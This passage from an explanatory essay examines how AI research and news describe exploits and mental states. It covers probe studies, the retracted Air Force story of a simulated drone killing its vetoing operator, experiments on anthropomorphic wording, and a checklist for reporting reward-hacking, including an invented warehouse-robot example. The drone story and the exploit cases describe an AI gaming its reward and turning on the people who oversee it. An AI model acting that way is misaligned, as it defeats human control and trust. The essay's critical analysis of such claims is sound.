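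Altmeyer and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which went viral on X with the claim that language models learn literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded a model's internal activity as it processed place names, then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from this activity. Altmeyer and colleagues tried the same thing with a small, untrained neural network. They fed it data about places, including blurred versions of the coordinates, mixed with many random numbers. A linear probe recovered a rough map of the world from this network too, though nobody would say that an untrained network understands geography.

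The demonstration shows that a successful probe isn't enough to establish understanding, but not that the language model's map reflected as little understanding as their network's. Altmeyer and colleagues included the coordinates in their network's input, whereas the language model received only names and must have learned the connection between names and locations in training. They also acknowledge that Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in a revised version. On the pressures, the paper gives a plausible argument with examples but doesn't measure how often experts overstate their results.

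### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary included an account of a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. In this account, the system started "realising" that the operator sometimes withheld permission, which kept it from earning points, and it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for this, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

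News outlets around the world reported the story in early June, many under headlines about a rogue drone that had killed its operator in a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson then told the news site Insider that the Air Force had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that the account had been a slip, and that it described a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

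Training that rewards a simulated drone only for destroying missile sites could strengthen a policy of attacking the operator who vetoes strikes. But someone would have to program the simulator to let the drone fire at its operator, treat the operator's death as lifting the veto instead of ending the mission, and keep awarding points afterwards. The optimizer would also need enough attempts to find this strategy. The published account of a drone attacking its operator mentioned none of this. A reporter who had asked how many training runs there had been, and in how many of them the drone attacked its operator, would have learned that no training runs had taken place. Like the story of the neural network that supposedly detected the weather instead of tanks, the drone story uses an undocumented experiment to illustrate a real problem.

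### Does the wording change what readers think?

Critics of human-like wording usually assume that it affects what readers believe. In *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, the think tank Brookings warns that saying AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things can make it unclear who is responsible for those systems. Researchers have tested such effects by giving people different descriptions of the same system.

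In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, changing only the name for a decision-making system. The name affected how complex the system seemed and how much people trusted it. But participants in studies like these often learn little else about a system, which Langer and colleagues suspected makes the name more influential.

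Later experiments that gave people fuller descriptions mostly found small effects or none. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two self-driving vehicles. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description, and the other had a plain one. Participants chose the product they would trust more, the one they thought would give better output, or both in turn.

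In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether wording changes how much responsibility readers assign to an AI and to the people who made it. They had 122 students read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the company's chatbot was a tool and the recommendation "was generated by" it. Students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

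| Experiment | Measure | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Share of choices: would trust it more | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Inie and colleagues | Share of choices: would give better output | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Petersen and Almor | Responsibility of the AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Petersen and Almor | Responsibility of the company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Petersen and Almor | Responsibility of the patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

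Both studies found exceptions. When asked which product they would trust, people chose the one with the human-like description about 56 percent of the time for recommender systems and personal assistants, but they preferred the one with the plain description for a legal adviser called Judy. Their comments suggest that they thought mostly about the product itself. One person, for example, would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

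In Petersen and Almor's experiment, the human-like wording made students with little experience of AI hold the chatbot more responsible, but didn't have this effect on more experienced students. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor suggest that experience protects readers because they already have an idea of how such systems work. They also report that the human-like wording shifted responsibility away from the company, but this result depends on a statistical model that accounts for experience, and the raw average went slightly the other way.

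Other studies of blame disagree as well. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, found that people can hold an AI more responsible for both good and bad outcomes when the wording makes it the agent. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* describes an experiment in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong advice that cost a user money. Describing the AI adviser in humanized rather than mechanical terms did not significantly affect blame or trust.

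The most thorough test so far is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into human-like and plain versions. In the human-like version of one article, readers were told that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The plain version used "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The 718 participants each read seven or eight pages of one version. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

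Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They could therefore distinguish evidence that wording has no effect from a lack of evidence either way. When they combined both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive for the other outcome, which was about whether AI will match human teachers.

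Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and some of their views changed a good deal. They had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). One reading session can therefore change opinions, but the change came from what the articles claimed.

A similar study with videos also suggests that content matters. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Only the companion video raised these ratings, and a second study with 604 people found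 the same result nine months later. The videos made different cases about what language models are, so they differed in much more than their verbs. People who watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

None of these experiments described an exploit. Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general, a subject on which most people already have opinions, rather than whether a particular program understood what it was doing. Someone who reads about a strange trick in a video game may know nothing about the program beyond what is in the article, which is closer to Langer's experiments. A writer who says the program "cheated" or "carefully planned" also claims that it knew a rule or looked ahead, and readers do seem to respond to claims.

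### Mental words and "mere machines"

Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have demonstrated. A writer could say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system "knows the answer". Researchers could write that they observed outputs with a benchmark score similar to people's, rather than that ChatGPT performs at a human level on the benchmark. Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand if the writer makes their scope clear.

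There is some evidence that it matters which mental capacities people attribute to AI. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused the difference, but it suggests that a vague warning against "humanizing" AI lumps together beliefs with different consequences.

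Cautious wording has its own problems. Some writers compare language models to libraries to avoid suggesting a mind, but Freire and colleagues note an objection that libraries don't combine and transform what they contain. The phrase "the output contains the answer" omits what matters most to a reader who wants to know what the model can do, which is whether it guessed correctly once or gets the answer right however someone phrases the question.

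*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that thinking of AI as a "mere machine" leads to predictions as bad as those from anthropomorphism. Its main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989, when he was world chess champion, that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue surprised him by sacrificing a pawn for a long-term advantage that he thought computers couldn't see. Kasparov wrote of sensing "a new kind of intelligence across the table". Deep Blue had found the move without any intuition about pawns, by searching a vast number of positions and judging them by fairly simple rules. It beat Kasparov in a match the next year.

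The example also shows when talk of goals is useful. Kasparov thought he won the 1996 match partly by working out the computer's priorities. It played superbly when it could find a way to win material or attack the king, but played aimlessly when he gave it nothing concrete to aim for. This description names particular goals and predicts what the computer will do when it can't pursue them, so it predicts much more than "a new kind of intelligence" does. Similarly, describing language models as "trying to pass the tests" predicted when they would use exploits, while describing them as "afraid of being shut down" did not.

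The two positions are closer than they sound. The website claims only that a program such as Deep Blue can behave as though it "wants to win" without having feelings. Ibrahim and Cheng also want researchers to use both kinds of thinking, since comparisons with people have led to useful techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning step by step. A writer who says that a program "wants" something should tell readers what behavior this predicts and whether anyone has tested that prediction.

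### What a report of an exploit should state

A reader can judge a surprising exploit much better if the report answers five questions:

- What earned points, and what did the makers want instead?
- How many attempts did the optimizer make, and in how many separate runs did it find the exploit?
- How often does the finished system repeat it?
- What happens when someone changes the task slightly?
- What does the system score when the exploit isn't available?

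If nobody knows an answer, the report should say so. Often nobody will know how many attempts a language model made in training. A report on a language model should also give the instructions the model was given, including any rule against the exploit.

Consider this invented sentence: "A warehouse robot has learned to cheat its bosses by pretending to deliver parcels." With equally invented figures, an informative version could read:

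> A program controlling a simulated warehouse robot earned a point whenever a parcel crossed the line at the loading bay. Its makers wanted it to deliver as many parcels as possible, but it learned to push one parcel back and forth across the line. This happened in 3 of 10 training runs, each with 2 million attempts. One of the resulting programs does this in 94 of 100 tests and averages 400 points, but it scores nothing if the line is a metre further away. When each parcel counts only once, it averages 4 points.

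The new version leaves out "cheat", "bosses" and "pretending" because the program had no information about a rule or about anyone to deceive. It also shows that almost all of the score came from the exploit, which depends on where the line is. It is too long for a headline, but "Scoring flaw lets simulated robot earn 400 points from one parcel" would fit.

A reporter could fairly make the stronger claim that the program had figured out how the scoring worked if it had found the trick on its first attempt in an unfamiliar warehouse, without earlier practice on similar tasks, and had found another way to score when someone moved the line.
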